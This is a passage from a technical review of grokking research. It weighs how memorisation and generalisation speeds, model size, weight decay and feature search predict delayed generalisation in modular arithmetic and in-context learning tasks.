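| Epoch | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 | The eventual dominant frequencies exceed 1.5 times an equal share |
| 40 | They exceed twice an equal share |
| 55 | Training accuracy reaches 99% |
| 95 | Held-out accuracy reaches 99% |

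The network was already learning the rule before it had fitted its training set, so memorisation and generalisation overlapped. Song and Ye chose the dominant frequencies from the end of the run, which guarantees that these frequencies grow at some point, but not that they grow so early. However, this result comes from one run with one seed.

The random starting weights seem to influence which frequencies win. In eight of ten runs, the eventual winners began with a share about 6% larger than average. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network that does modular addition, frequencies compete within each neuron and the starting weights determine which one wins.

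### A fitted law, and a disagreement about size

Song and Ye found that T_gen roughly follows a power law in the prime p and the number of parameters P:

$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{a}P^{-b}, \qquad A \approx 8.02 \times 10^8,\quad a \approx -0.452,\quad b \approx 1.11$$

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the time to find the rule by slightly more than half. For the prime 113, the law gives about 740 epochs at width 32 and 180 at width 64. As networks shrink, T_mem rises exponentially, much faster than the time to find the rule, so the two curves can cross.

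The negative exponent for p is a little misleading because the law gives time in epochs, not steps. At a fixed network size, it gives 15% fewer epochs for the prime 139 than for 97. But the larger table takes 19 steps per epoch instead of 10, so the number of steps rises by about 60%.

The law summarises measurements, and Song and Ye's theoretical models don't reproduce either exponent. They fitted it only to networks with a capacity fraction above 0.22, which for the prime 113 means widths up to 84. At width 128, outside that range, it predicts about 40 epochs, whereas the traced run took 95.

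In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Anish Kataria fitted a similar law to a simpler kind of network, with two hidden layers and no attention. The 384 configurations combined two tasks, three widths, four training fractions, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. In the 297 runs that reached 95% held-out accuracy, the number of steps roughly followed

$$T_{\text{gen}} \propto H^{-0.27} D^{-2.04} \eta^{-0.50} \lambda^{-0.64}$$

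where H is the width, D the fraction of the table in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the training data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width saves only 17%.

To compare this with Song and Ye's result, the exponents must be on the same scale. Kataria's networks have 9.6 times as many parameters when they are four times as wide, so the parameter count grows as width to the power 1.63. Dividing the width exponent of −0.27 by 1.63 gives a parameter exponent of −0.17. With a 99% threshold, like Song and Ye's, the width exponent is −0.19 and the parameter exponent is −0.12. Four more runs traced by Song and Ye, at widths from 64 to 512, give a third estimate.

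| Networks | Parameters | Width exponent | Parameter exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformers (fitted law, p = 113) | 21,000 to 246,000 | −2.05 | −1.11 |
| Networks without attention (99% threshold) | 100,000 to 960,000 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Larger Transformers (four runs) | 146,000 to 8.5 million | −0.12 | −0.06 |

Doubling the parameters would save 54% of the time according to the first row and 8% according to the second. Network size is a more likely reason for this gap than design, because the first and last rows come from the same design and training settings and disagree just as much. Extra parameters help a lot when a network is small for its task, and then the benefit levels off. This would also explain why the fitted law underestimates the time at width 128. Song and Ye found that very wide networks learned more slowly again at a fixed learning rate. No single exponent can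 describe a curve like that, so the estimated saving depends on which network sizes a researcher measures.

The evidence for levelling off is weak, because the four traced runs had one seed each and their times did not fall steadily with width. Kataria's exponent comes from a fit to only three widths that excludes runs that never generalised. Dropout may also have handicapped Song and Ye's narrowest networks and made the first exponent steeper.

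### Weight decay and the time to generalise

The two studies agree better on weight decay. In a separate experiment at the prime 113, with weight decay strengths λ from 0.01 to 1, Song and Ye found that T_gen was proportional to λ^(−0.51), so quadrupling λ roughly halved the time. Kataria's exponent was −0.64.

In simple theory, a network generalises once weight decay has shrunk its weights by a certain factor, so doubling the decay should halve the wait (an exponent of −1). *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) both derive this relationship. The first paper tested it with ten seeds per setting. When weight decay rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, the average time to generalise fell only sixfold, from 12,700 steps to 2,100.

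That does not necessarily contradict the theory, which concerns the generalisation delay, not all of T_gen. The paper's adjusted times imply that the delay fell about twelvefold, from roughly 12,100 steps to 990. The rest of T_gen was spent memorising, which stronger weight decay did not shorten. T_gen is measured from the start of training, so it includes this memorising time and should depend less on weight decay than the delay does. This may also explain much of Song and Ye's weaker exponent, because many of their small networks had little or no delay.

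Song and Ye suggest a different explanation based on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the values inside a network. With normalisation, the direction of the weights matters more than their size. Under certain conditions, each training step turns the weights by an angle proportional to √λ, so the time needed to turn them through a fixed angle is proportional to 1/√λ. In a simpler network that learned subtraction, they measured an exponent of −0.45 with normalisation throughout and −0.94 without it. But they haven't shown that the conditions hold in their Transformers. Kataria's exponent is also well short of −1, although the formula for those networks contains no normalisation.

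None of these power laws can hold for every strength of weight decay. In the ten-seed experiment, no network generalised within the budget at strengths of 0.01 or less, only three of ten did at 2, and none did at 5. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) gives some direct evidence that the size of the weights matters. When that size was held fixed during training, the time to grok grew exponentially with the chosen size.

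### Deriving the time from the task

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues tried to derive how long a network takes to learn the rule. They used a toy network that learns to add ordinary numbers. It gives each number a position, adds the two positions, and passes the total to a decoder, which outputs the answer. Suppose the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same total as those of 6 and 8. A decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will then get 5 + 9 right without having seen it. If the numbers' positions are evenly spaced along a line, this works for every sum.

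Their theory leaves out the decoder. It assumes that whenever two training examples have the same answer, training pulls the positions towards making the two totals equal. The pulls act like springs, so any departure from even spacing shrinks exponentially, and the slowest part to shrink determines the total time. If that part shrinks at rate r and the learning rate is η, the number of steps is about

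$$n \approx \frac{1}{r\,\eta}$$

With fewer training examples there are fewer springs, and r falls. For the numbers 0 to 9, if the training set contains less than about 40% of the sums, some numbers are usually free to move out of line. Then r is zero and nothing forces the network to find the even spacing. Toy networks trained in experiments also changed behaviour at about this fraction. Above it, they needed fewer steps as the data increased, as the theory predicts, but the predicted times matched the measured ones only roughly.

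Because there is a critical fraction, Kataria's exponent of −2.04 for data can't hold everywhere. Close to that fraction, the time must rise faster than any fixed power allows. In the original grokking experiments, which used a different table, the rise in time as the training set shrank from 30% to 25% of the table corresponds to an exponent of about −10.

The formula comes closer than T_gen to measuring only the time needed to learn the rule, because the theory leaves out memorisation. In an actual network, however, the decoder also has to learn, and it can memorise. To see how this mattered, Liu and colleagues gave the positions and the decoder separate learning rates. With a fast decoder and slow positions, the network memorised. When the positions moved somewhat faster than the decoder, it generalised without a delay. A very slow decoder delayed generalisation even though the positions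 moved quickly. These results support the speed-race account more directly than a comparison of finished runs, because the experimenters set the speeds.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) later derived times for another simple system, a solvable model that must pick out a useful signal among many irrelevant features. In that model, grokking can happen without weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent it.

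### Most of the time goes on finding the features

A network has to find suitable features and then learn to use them. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, separated these steps by supplying the features. In their main task, the network learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, training on 40% of the possible pairs. Each feature is a list of 120 values, one for each possible rearrangement. The researchers used the task's symmetries to calculate, before training, a 16-dimensional subspace of features that is sufficient for the rule. For modular addition, the same calculation gives the waves around a circle.

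All twenty ordinary networks memorised their training sets within 390 steps, but the median network took 64,050 steps to reach 95% held-out accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues confined the network's first layer to the right subspace and changed nothing else, the median fell to 150 steps. The median ordinary network therefore spent more than 99% of its time finding the right features, and learning to use them took less time than memorising.

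Networks restricted to a random 16-dimensional subspace never even fitted their training sets. This is evidence against the explanation that the network generalised quickly only because 16 dimensions left too little room to memorise. Jeong and colleagues also trained networks without the restriction, after rotating the starting weights part of the way towards the right subspace. Generalisation time still fell, whereas rotating the weights towards a random subspace had no effect.

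The time depended on the starting position in a regular way. If α is the fraction of the first layer that starts in the right subspace (measured by squared size), the number of steps followed

$$T_{\text{gen}} = t_0 + C\,\alpha^{-q}$$

with t₀, C and q fitted to the data. An ordinary random start has α ≈ 0.133, because the subspace takes up 16 of 120 dimensions. Jeong and colleagues fitted the curve using only rotated starts, and it predicted 63,158 steps for ordinary networks, within 1.4% of the true median. The form of the curve held up in a second set of seeds, but the exponent changed from 3.2 to 4.4, so the formula is not a universal law.

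They also intervened partway through ordinary runs. Rotating the first layer towards the right subspace at step 5,000 made the delay 2.2 times shorter, but doing so at step 30,000 made it only 1.4 times shorter, as one would expect if the network had already moved part of the way there on its own.

For much of the delay, the networks were using parity, a feature that could not solve the task. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the parities of two rearrangements determine the parity of their combination. At step 10,000, parity made up 96% of the rule-like part of the network's output. But it only narrows 120 possible answers to 60, so a network relying on it alone can't get more than one in 60 right.

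The time needed to find the rule depends heavily on the training method. With small batches, the search ran about forty times faster in epochs, while memorising took about three times longer, so the two finished almost together. Supplying the right subspace still made generalisation 74 times faster. Better starting features or a different optimiser can therefore greatly shorten T_gen, so a long T_gen doesn't mean that a rule is inherently slow to learn. Jeong and colleagues confirmed the effect on twelve groups and on Transformers with up to twelve layers, but all the tasks had an exact algebraic structure. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the right subspace in advance for tasks without one.

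## Do the two times predict when memorising comes first? The modular division test

Because T_mem falls faster than T_gen as a network widens, the two should be equal at some size, called the crossing point. On the speed-race account, only networks larger than that should generalise after a delay. Song and Ye located the crossing point for each of the ten primes from 97 to 139 and compared it with the size at which delays began.

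### What counts as a delay

Song and Ye measured the delay from the first epoch with 99% training accuracy to the first with 98% held-out accuracy. The delays come from the same runs as T_gen, with ten seeds for each prime and width. The main comparison covers widths from 20 to 256.

A network size counts as grokking only if all ten seeds have a positive delay. The onset is the smallest size that passes this test, and Song and Ye accept it only if they know that every smaller size they measured fails the test.

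A size meets this definition only if the runs with every seed show a delay, but even a delay of one epoch counts. For the prime 113, one epoch is 13 training steps, compared with a delay of hundreds of thousands of steps in the best-known grokking run.

### Room to memorise, but no delay

Song and Ye describe three regimes. The smallest networks underfit, doing badly even on the training examples. In medium-sized networks, training and held-out accuracy become high together, while large networks grok.

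The smaller networks in the middle regime probably find the rule because they don't have room to store the training set. In a separate set of 400 runs at the prime 113, Song and Ye included four widths, from 20 to 32, at which the estimated capacity is less than the 43,300 bits needed to store the labels. At width 20 it is less than a third of that. Of the 100 runs at these four widths, 88 reached 99% held-out accuracy.

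But the middle regime continues well past the size at which the labels would fit. For the prime 113, the estimated capacity reaches 43,300 bits at about 55,000 parameters, or width 38. Song and Ye's onsets grow roughly as the prime to the power 3.15, and their fitted curve puts the onset for 113 much later, near 140,000 parameters. Between these two sizes, networks have enough estimated capacity to memorise everything, yet some or all of their runs generalise without a delay.

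"Enough capacity" is a slight overstatement for part of this range, because networks of widths 50 and 52 failed to memorise the matching random labels in 30,000 epochs. Width 56 is a better example, because both test runs memorised the labels, though they took more than 10,000 epochs, far longer than learning to divide. This is the experiment's best evidence for the speed-race account, since a network of that size can store the whole training set and lack of room can't explain why it generalises at once.

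The capacity needed to store the data also grows too slowly with the prime to explain the onset. As the prime increases from 97 to 139, the number of bits to store rises 2.2-fold, while the onset rises about 3.1-fold. The fitted laws for the two times predict that the crossing point rises about 3.6-fold, which is too steep but closer to the onset's rise.

Comparing the two times assumes that the network can memorise at all. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, built networks that often cannot. Whatever its width, such a network can output only combinations of k + 1 fixed waves, where the designer chooses k. With k = 2 it can represent a + b but not a + 2b, which needs k = 3. In 585 runs, the networks almost immediately learned the tasks they could represent, with no gap between training and held-out accuracy. On the other tasks,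 training accuracy stayed at chance. A simple algebraic check that doesn't use learning speed predicted the outcome in 99.8% of runs.

Kam and colleagues also added a bottleneck to a standard network and widened the bottleneck step by step. The network first failed to fit the data, then memorised without generalising, and then grokked with a delay that *shrank* as capacity grew. No intermediate capacity produced immediate generalisation. Song and Ye's sequence may therefore be specific to their networks and training settings.

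### How close the crossing point comes

Song and Ye located both the crossing point and the onset for all ten primes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.988, which for ten primes means that both put them in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours in the ranking.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because larger primes have larger tables and need larger networks before delays appear, so any quantity that grows with the prime would rank the onsets fairly well. Song and Ye's regressions provide a better test, and they show that the crossing point improves on predictions from the prime alone. A formula that predicts the onset from the prime alone leaves about 23 times as much squared error as one that also uses the crossing point. With the capacity estimate in place of the prime, the factor is about 25. Adding the prime to a formula that already uses the crossing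 point made no detectable difference, although a small one could easily go undetected with only ten data points.

The crossing point predicts the actual size less accurately. It was too large for every prime, typically by 48%. Song and Ye considered whether defining the onset with the shortest delay and a 98% threshold for held-out accuracy might explain this, but both choices should raise the onset towards the crossing point and so narrow the gap. With 99% thresholds throughout, the typical crossing point was about twice the onset, and they could locate only nine of the ten onsets.

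They also tried replacing the shortest delay with the average or the median. Some of the smaller networks had runs that never finished, so the average and median delays at those sizes were unknown and none of the ten onsets could be located. The result therefore applies to the size at which *every* seed has a delay. It doesn't show whether the crossing point predicts the size at which a typical run starts to have one.

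A more serious problem is that the predictor and the outcome share data. T_gen is the epoch at which a run reaches 99% held-out accuracy, and the delay depends on when the same run reaches 98%. If the networks for one prime happen to learn the rule slowly, their T_gen rises and their delays lengthen. The higher T_gen moves the crossing point to a smaller size, and the longer delays move the onset the same way, so the crossing point and the onset would move together even if T_mem had nothing to do with the onset. This could account for some of the improvement over the prime alone, which depends on the crossing point tracking how individual primes depart from the general trend. Song and Ye acknowledge the overlap and call the crossing point an empirical diagnostic, not an independent forecast. Taking T_gen from half of the seeds and the delays from the other half would remove the shared chance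 variation.

### A worked example

The calculation below expresses the effect of an error of this kind in epochs, using the prime 113 as an example. It uses Song and Ye's power law for T_gen and the steeper of their two curves for T_mem, 2.94 e^(15.5 f), where f is the capacity fraction, but the calculation itself is not theirs.

| Width | Parameters | f | T_mem (epochs) | T_gen (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
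| 56 | 113,500 | 0.49 | 5,400 | 235 |
| 64 | 146,100 | 0.38 | 1,000 | 175 |
| 72 | 182,800 | 0.30 | 310 | 140 |
| 83 | 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 343,500 | 0.16 | 35 | 70 |

The laws cross near 240,000 parameters, where both times are about 100 epochs. At width 64, all ten seeds fitted the training set before they generalised, with a shortest delay of 3 epochs, even though T_mem is nearly six times T_gen. If the faster solution always came first, there should be no delay at this width.

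The networks fitted 6,328 division examples in fewer than about 175 epochs on average, but needed more than four times as long to fit the same number of random examples. The fitted law does not explain this difference, since the two runs that measured T_mem directly at this width averaged 814 epochs. Dropout does not explain it either, because Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on in both experiments.

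So the networks can't have fitted the division table just by storing its entries at the speed measured in the random-label control. The developing rule probably supplied many of the training answers, and the networks would then only need to store the ones that the unfinished rule still got wrong. In the run that Song and Ye traced at width 128, the rule's frequencies were already growing before the network had fitted its training set. Division examples could instead be much easier to store than random strings, but this is less likely because their inputs resemble each other more, which should make them harder to store.

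If so, a short delay may only mean that the network had a small advantage on examples it had seen while it was learning the rule for all of them. It doesn't mean that the network first found a memorising solution and later replaced it. The onset would then be the size at which storage becomes fast enough to give every run this advantage. That size should depend on how T_mem compares with T_gen, which would explain the strong correlation. It should also be smaller than the size at which the two times are equal, because partial storage takes less time than storing everything, which would explain why the crossing point is always too large.

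This reading fits the results. On this reading, they are evidence that the relative speeds of storage and rule learning influence the delay, but not that a network near the onset completes one solution and then the other.

### A prime beyond which no network should grok

The fitted laws also make a surprising prediction about larger primes. Write the laws as T_mem = B e^(γf) and T_gen = A p^a P^(−b), and let x = γf. Setting the two times equal and taking logarithms gives

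$$x - b\ln x = R(p), \qquad R(p) = \ln\frac{A p^a}{B} - b \ln \frac{\gamma K}{C}$$

where K is the number of bits to store and C the capacity per parameter. The left side depends on how full the network is, and its lowest possible value is b(1 − ln b), or about 0.99. The right side depends only on the prime. It is about 2.14 for 113 and falls as the prime grows. At a critical prime of 167.9 it drops to 0.99, and for larger primes the equation has no solution. T_gen would then be shorter than T_mem in networks of every size, so none should grok consistently.

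This happens because, as networks grow, the law for T_mem levels off at about 3 epochs while the law for T_gen keeps falling. For smaller primes, the two laws therefore cross twice, and grokking is expected only between the crossings. For the prime 113, the second crossing would be near 5 million parameters. As the prime grows, the crossings move closer together until they meet at about 1.8 million parameters.

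Song and Ye estimated the uncertainty in the critical prime by resampling their ten primes, which gave an interval from 149 to 193. This interval does not account for unfinished runs or the choice of seeds.

They trained networks on larger primes, again with ten seeds per size. Above 168, they found five counterexamples, which are sizes at which every seed had a delay. Three were at the prime 173, one at 181 and one at 191. These contradict the estimate of 167.9 but not the interval around it. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they sampled had a delay in all ten seeds.

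The prime 197 is the most informative test. Extrapolating the trend in onsets from the ten smaller primes gives an onset for 197 of about 810,000 parameters. Song and Ye trained networks of eighteen widths, from 110,000 to 10 million parameters, and at every width at least one seed had no delay. The crossing laws therefore predicted this result better than the trend did, and their prediction would have been hard to get right by luck.

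However, the outcome depends on very small differences. Of 177 runs at these eighteen widths, 31 had delays, which lasted 1 to 6 epochs. At another width, 316, eight of the ten seeds had delays of 1 or 2 epochs and the other two had none. In a separate study with five seeds, a network of about the same size had a delay in every seed, so the prime 197 does have an onset if the test requires five positive delays instead of ten.

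Networks can also have delays when there is no onset. In the five-seed study, networks of width 1,000 at the prime 149 had an average delay of 36 epochs, but they did not count as grokking consistently because at least one seed had no delay.

Song and Ye fitted both laws to capacity fractions above 0.22, but the two crossings meet at 0.07, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The law for T_gen is the less reliable of the two at such low fractions, because extra parameters seem to do little to reduce T_gen once a network is large. If T_gen levels off, T_mem can stay below it in large networks, and grokking need not disappear at any prime.

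Song and Ye also tested whether grokking at 197 would return when they reduced the training set, since a smaller one takes less time to memorise. With five seeds per size, it did:

| Share of the table used for training | Onset at p = 197 (parameters) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 760,000 |
| 30% | 210,000 |
| 25% | 110,000 |

The speed-race account predicts this result, but so would most other accounts. Less data also makes the rule slower to learn. Halving the data makes learning the rule take about four times as long, according to the power law in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. The result doesn't show whether the delays returned because of faster memorising, slower rule learning or both.

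### Checking the order size by size

The five-seed study avoided the fitted laws altogether. Song and Ye measured both times directly for eleven primes from 149 to 197, with ten widths for each. A selection of the results, with sizes in millions of parameters:

| Prime | Crossing, fitted laws | Crossing, measured | Onset | Sizes where the order was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 9 of 9 |
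| 157 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 8 of 9 |
| 167 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6 of 10 |
| 173 | none | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5 of 10 |
| 181 | none | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| 191 | none | 10 | 4.3 | 8 of 10 |
| 197 | none | 12 | 3.3 | 8 of 10 |

The fitted laws were accurate for primes up to 167, where the predicted and measured crossings differed by at most 24%. The laws predict no crossing for any of the six larger primes, but the measured times do cross. The crossing at 197 is uncertain because it appeared in only 84% of resamples of the seeds. Overall, the critical prime seems to be a product of the fitted curves rather than a property of the networks.

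The last column gives the simplest test of the claim about order. For each size, Song and Ye checked whether T_mem was shorter than T_gen exactly when every seed had a delay. Across all eleven primes, this held in 77 of the 106 cases they could score (73%). It held in 32 of 36 cases for the four smallest primes, but in only 45 of 70 for the other seven. At 173 and 181, comparing the two times was no more accurate than a coin toss.

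Some of these failures are to be expected, because many delays at the larger primes last only an epoch or two and could easily have come out as zero. When delays are this short, neither the failures nor the successes are much evidence for or against the speed-race account.

The size of the error also varied more than in the main experiment. The measured crossing was smaller than the onset at 149, 167, 173 and 181, but more than twice the onset at 191 and nearly four times the onset at 197. Dividing every crossing point by 1.48 would correct the main results fairly well, but it wouldn't work here.

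### Other settings and tasks

The results so far all use the same training settings. Song and Ye repeated the experiment with other settings, and with addition and multiplication in place of division, using four or five seeds. Each case in the table below is one prime at one setting, and it is usable only if both the crossing point and the onset can be located.

| What varied | Usable cases | Rank correlation | Crossing point ÷ onset (median) |
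|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the starting weights | 5 of 15 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| Share of the table used for training | 14 of 25 | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Depth (2 to 10 layers) | 2 of 25 | too few | too few |
| Addition | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| Multiplication | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 2.5 |

Most of the missing cases are inconclusive, not failures of the prediction. Sometimes the two times did not cross within the range of widths tested. Sometimes runs of a smaller network had not finished, so Song and Ye could not tell whether that network would have been the onset. For deeper networks, 16 of the 25 cases had no measured crossing and 23 had no identifiable onset, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about them.

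The weight-decay results are more damaging because there are enough of them to show that the predictions fit poorly. On a standard measure of agreement between predicted and observed values, where 1 is perfect, the main experiment scored 0.70 and this one scored 0.12. The error also changed with the strength of the decay. At a strength of 0.3, all six primes were usable and the crossing point ranked them perfectly, but it was typically 2.5 times too large. At 0.01, it was 4.6 times too large, based on three primes. At 3, the strongest decay tested, no case was usable.

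Addition and multiplication support the prediction better than division does. The crossing point ranked the five primes perfectly for addition and almost perfectly for multiplication. It was about two and a half times too large for both, so it would need a different correction from division. As before, though, anything that grows with the prime will rank five primes well. Song and Ye tested in each sweep whether the crossing point improved on a prediction from the prime and the setting alone. They detected an improvement only when they varied the share of the table used for training, and even there the evidence was modest (p = 0.037, with no adjustment for the number of tests).

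The crossing point may therefore be useful for comparing primes under fixed settings, once a few onsets are known and the error can be corrected. It cannot yet predict the onset for a new architecture or weight decay strength. Measuring T_gen for a new setting also requires training networks on the actual task, and those runs would already show whether the networks grok.

### How the claim changed between versions

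The paper's wording became more cautious over 2026. Song and Ye titled the version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, and described grokking in it as the outcome of a competition between two measurable speeds. The November 2026 version has a question as its title and a weaker main claim, that the crossing point correlates with the size at which consistent grokking begins.

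The analysis changed as well. An earlier full version had called the crossing point a sufficient statistic for the onset, meaning that other information adds nothing once the crossing point is known. The test was whether the dropout rate improved the prediction, which it could not have done because dropout was 20% in every run of the main experiment. Song and Ye later replaced this test with the comparisons against the prime and the capacity estimate, which the crossing point could have failed.

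In the earlier version, Song and Ye had also concluded that the prediction held under every change of setting. They counted 42 usable cases for weight decay, 15 for the size of the starting weights and 15 for the learning rate, compared with 19, 5 and 6 in the later version. Much of the drop occurred because they stopped accepting an onset when the result for a smaller network was unknown, and compared settings only where they had the same seeds for each. Under these stricter rules, the main result barely changed, with the rank correlation going from 0.976 to 0.988, but most of the evidence that it extends to other settings was lost.

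Neither version justifies the word "determines" in the ICML title. Justifying it would take an experiment that changes T_mem but not T_gen, or the reverse, and checks whether the onset moves as predicted. Weight decay, learning rate, depth and the amount of training data can each affect both times.

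## How one solution slows the other: in-context learning

Tasks based on in-context learning make it easier to change either T_mem or T_gen without affecting the other. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input and apply it without changing its weights. For example, a model that reads a few made-up words with their meanings can then give the meaning of one of them. The alternative is in-weights learning, in which the network recalls an answer it stored during training.

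### A task that either route can solve

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, generated K items, each a list of 63 random numbers. (K counts items here, not bits.) They randomly labelled each item +1 or −1 and kept that label throughout training. Each training sequence has N labelled items, followed by a repeat of one of them without its label, and the network has to supply the missing label. With words in place of the lists of numbers, a very short sequence might be: fern +1, drum −1, kite −1, drum ?

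The network can find the earlier "drum" and copy its label, which is the rule solution, or it can recall that the label of "drum" is always −1, which is the memorising solution. Both give the right answer in training, but two tests distinguish them. The first uses new items, so only copying works. The second uses familiar items but leaves the final one out of the earlier sequence, so only recall works.

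Nguyen and Reddy trained a one-layer Transformer with 100 labelled items in each sequence. When the dataset had far fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorised the labels and never learned to copy. When the dataset had far more, the network learned to copy and memorised very little. The switch between the two was sharp. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) reports the same kind of switch in a Transformer built as an electronic circuit, so the switch doesn't depend on the details of one computer model.

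Nguyen and Reddy tested whether the network lacked the capacity to memorise a large dataset, and concluded that it had enough capacity but not enough time.

### Suppression through a shared loss

Their theory describes a simplified network that adds the outputs of two parts. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers that receives only the final item, so it can only recall. The other is an attention head, which compares the final item with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their labels. It has two adjustable numbers: β sets how much extra weight goes to items that match the final one, and w sets how much the averaged label contributes to the prediction. Among 100 items, the matching one gets a share e^β/(e^β + 99) of the weight, which is 1% at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and more than 99% at β = 10. The network can copy the matching item's label once both β and w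 are large.

Because the network adds the two outputs before making its prediction, both parts share one loss. Gradient descent changes each part according to the error that remains, so anything the MLP gets right leaves less for the attention head to learn from. Early in training, β and w grow as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

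Here c₁ is the probability that the MLP, on its own, gives to the wrong label, averaged over the dataset. It is 1/2 while the MLP is guessing and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. c₂ also depends on the MLP's progress, but it matters little while w is small. Growth is slow in long sequences because the matching item starts with only about 1/N of the weight. Growth also accelerates, because increasing w makes β grow faster and vice versa. The network therefore shows no sign of copying for a long time, then abruptly learns to copy.

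Since c₁ multiplies both equations, memorising slows copying without changing the path it follows. When c₁ has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, copying develops at half its original speed, and if the MLP memorises everything, copying stops developing. Early in training, the attention head contributes too little to the predictions to slow memorising in turn.

With the clock at full speed, copying would take a time of about

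$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\, e^{-\beta_0}$$

where β₀ is the random starting value of β. The slowed clock shows a time of

$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$$

and copying appears when this reaches t_ICL. The most the clock will ever show is I_K(∞), so the network learns to copy only if

$$t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K(\infty)$$

This is the condition T_gen < T_mem with cleaner definitions of both times. t_ICL is the time for a network that cannot memorise, so unlike Song and Ye's T_gen, it includes no delay caused by memorising. I_K(∞) adds up all the error the MLP leaves uncorrected during training, so it accounts for partial memorising and needs no accuracy threshold.

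### Too little room or too little time

The condition separates two reasons why a network might learn to copy. If the network doesn't have enough capacity to memorise the dataset, c₁ never falls to zero and I_K(∞) is infinite. The network then always learns to copy eventually, however slowly. Nguyen and Reddy call this the capacity-constrained regime. The same thing can happen in a network with enough capacity if most items are so rare in training that it never memorises them.

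In the second regime, the network could memorise everything, so I_K(∞) is finite, and the outcome depends on which process is faster. Nguyen and Reddy call this differential learning kinetics. To find out which regime their network was in, they trained the MLP alone on datasets of 500 to 50,000 items. This is a random-label control with the same items as the real task. I_K(∞) was finite for all these datasets, so the switch at 10,000 items belongs to the second regime.

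A rough calculation supports them. Ten thousand binary labels take up 10,000 bits, and an MLP of this size has at least about 300,000 weights, so the network has to store about 0.03 bits per weight. Even Song and Ye's low estimate of capacity, 0.785 bits per parameter in a different kind of network, is more than twenty times that.

Memorisation time in these experiments grew as K^0.7, so memorising twice as many items took about 1.6 times as many steps, and the average item needed about 19% fewer exposures. This agrees with Attri and Guth, whose image classifier needed fewer epochs to fit larger sets of random labels. The growth is also much slower than under Song and Ye's exponential law, which describes networks much closer to capacity.

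### How far the threshold moves

The time needed to learn to copy is proportional to N, and the time needed to memorise is proportional to K^0.7. The two times are equal at the threshold, so the theory predicts that the number of items at the threshold, K, grows as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. Nguyen and Reddy trained the full Transformer at many values of N and K and measured an exponent of 1.41.

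If the sequences double in length, from 100 labelled items to 200, copying takes twice as long to learn. For memorising to take twice as long too, the dataset must be 2^1.43 ≈ 2.7 times as large, so the threshold rises from about 10,000 items to about 27,000. A network trained on 20,000 items should then learn to copy if the sequences are short and memorise if they are long. A limit on capacity can't explain this difference, because the network has the same labels to store in both cases.

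This is better evidence for the speed-race account than the crossing points in modular division. The exponent for memorising came from separate MLPs that never saw a full sequence, so the predictor and the outcome share no data. Nguyen and Reddy also tested the predicted time to learn to copy by giving the Transformer new items at every step, which made memorising impossible. The median time was proportional to N, as predicted, with about 100 seeds at each length, and the same held for a two-layer Transformer. However, the theory contains an unknown constant, so it predicts how the threshold moves but not its position.

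Another of their experiments suggests that the time needed to find the rule can depend on an accidental feature of the data. The label to be copied comes from one of the items in the sequence, so it is slightly more likely to be whichever label is more common there. Although this weak correlation is unrelated to matching items, it pushes w in the right direction at the start. When Nguyen and Reddy removed it by putting exactly 50 labels of each kind in every sequence, the network never learned to copy with many of the random seeds, and the threshold rose greatly.

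### Why seeds split into two groups

Near the threshold, networks that differ only in their random seed learn different solutions. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks on 9,666 items. Most of the networks that learned to copy did so fairly early, and very few did so late. The rest still had not learned to copy when training ended after about 450,000 steps.

They differ because of the starting value β₀. It appears in an exponent, so small differences in it have noticeable effects. A network that starts at −0.1 needs 22% longer to learn to copy than one that starts at 0.1, which raises its threshold by about a third. A dataset can therefore be above the threshold for one seed and below it for another.

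Because the clock slows down, few networks learn to copy late. The clock runs at nearly full speed at first, and a network with a short enough t_ICL learns to copy during that time. The clock then approaches its final value slowly, and only a network whose t_ICL lies in the narrow range the clock covers in this slow phase can learn to copy late. Averaging over seeds hides this pattern, since a group in which half the networks copy perfectly and half never learn has the same average as one in which every network copies half the time.

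### Why the in-context solution can fade

In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that Transformers can acquire in-context learning and later lose it if training continues, the reverse of grokking.

In the theory of Nguyen and Reddy, learning to copy reverses the direction of the suppression. Copying now gets nearly every training answer right, which leaves little error for the MLP to learn from. Its gradient shrinks by a factor of about e^(−w), so memorising slows down dramatically but doesn't stop. Without weight decay, w would go on growing and copying would last. With weight decay of strength λ on w, the loss is approximately

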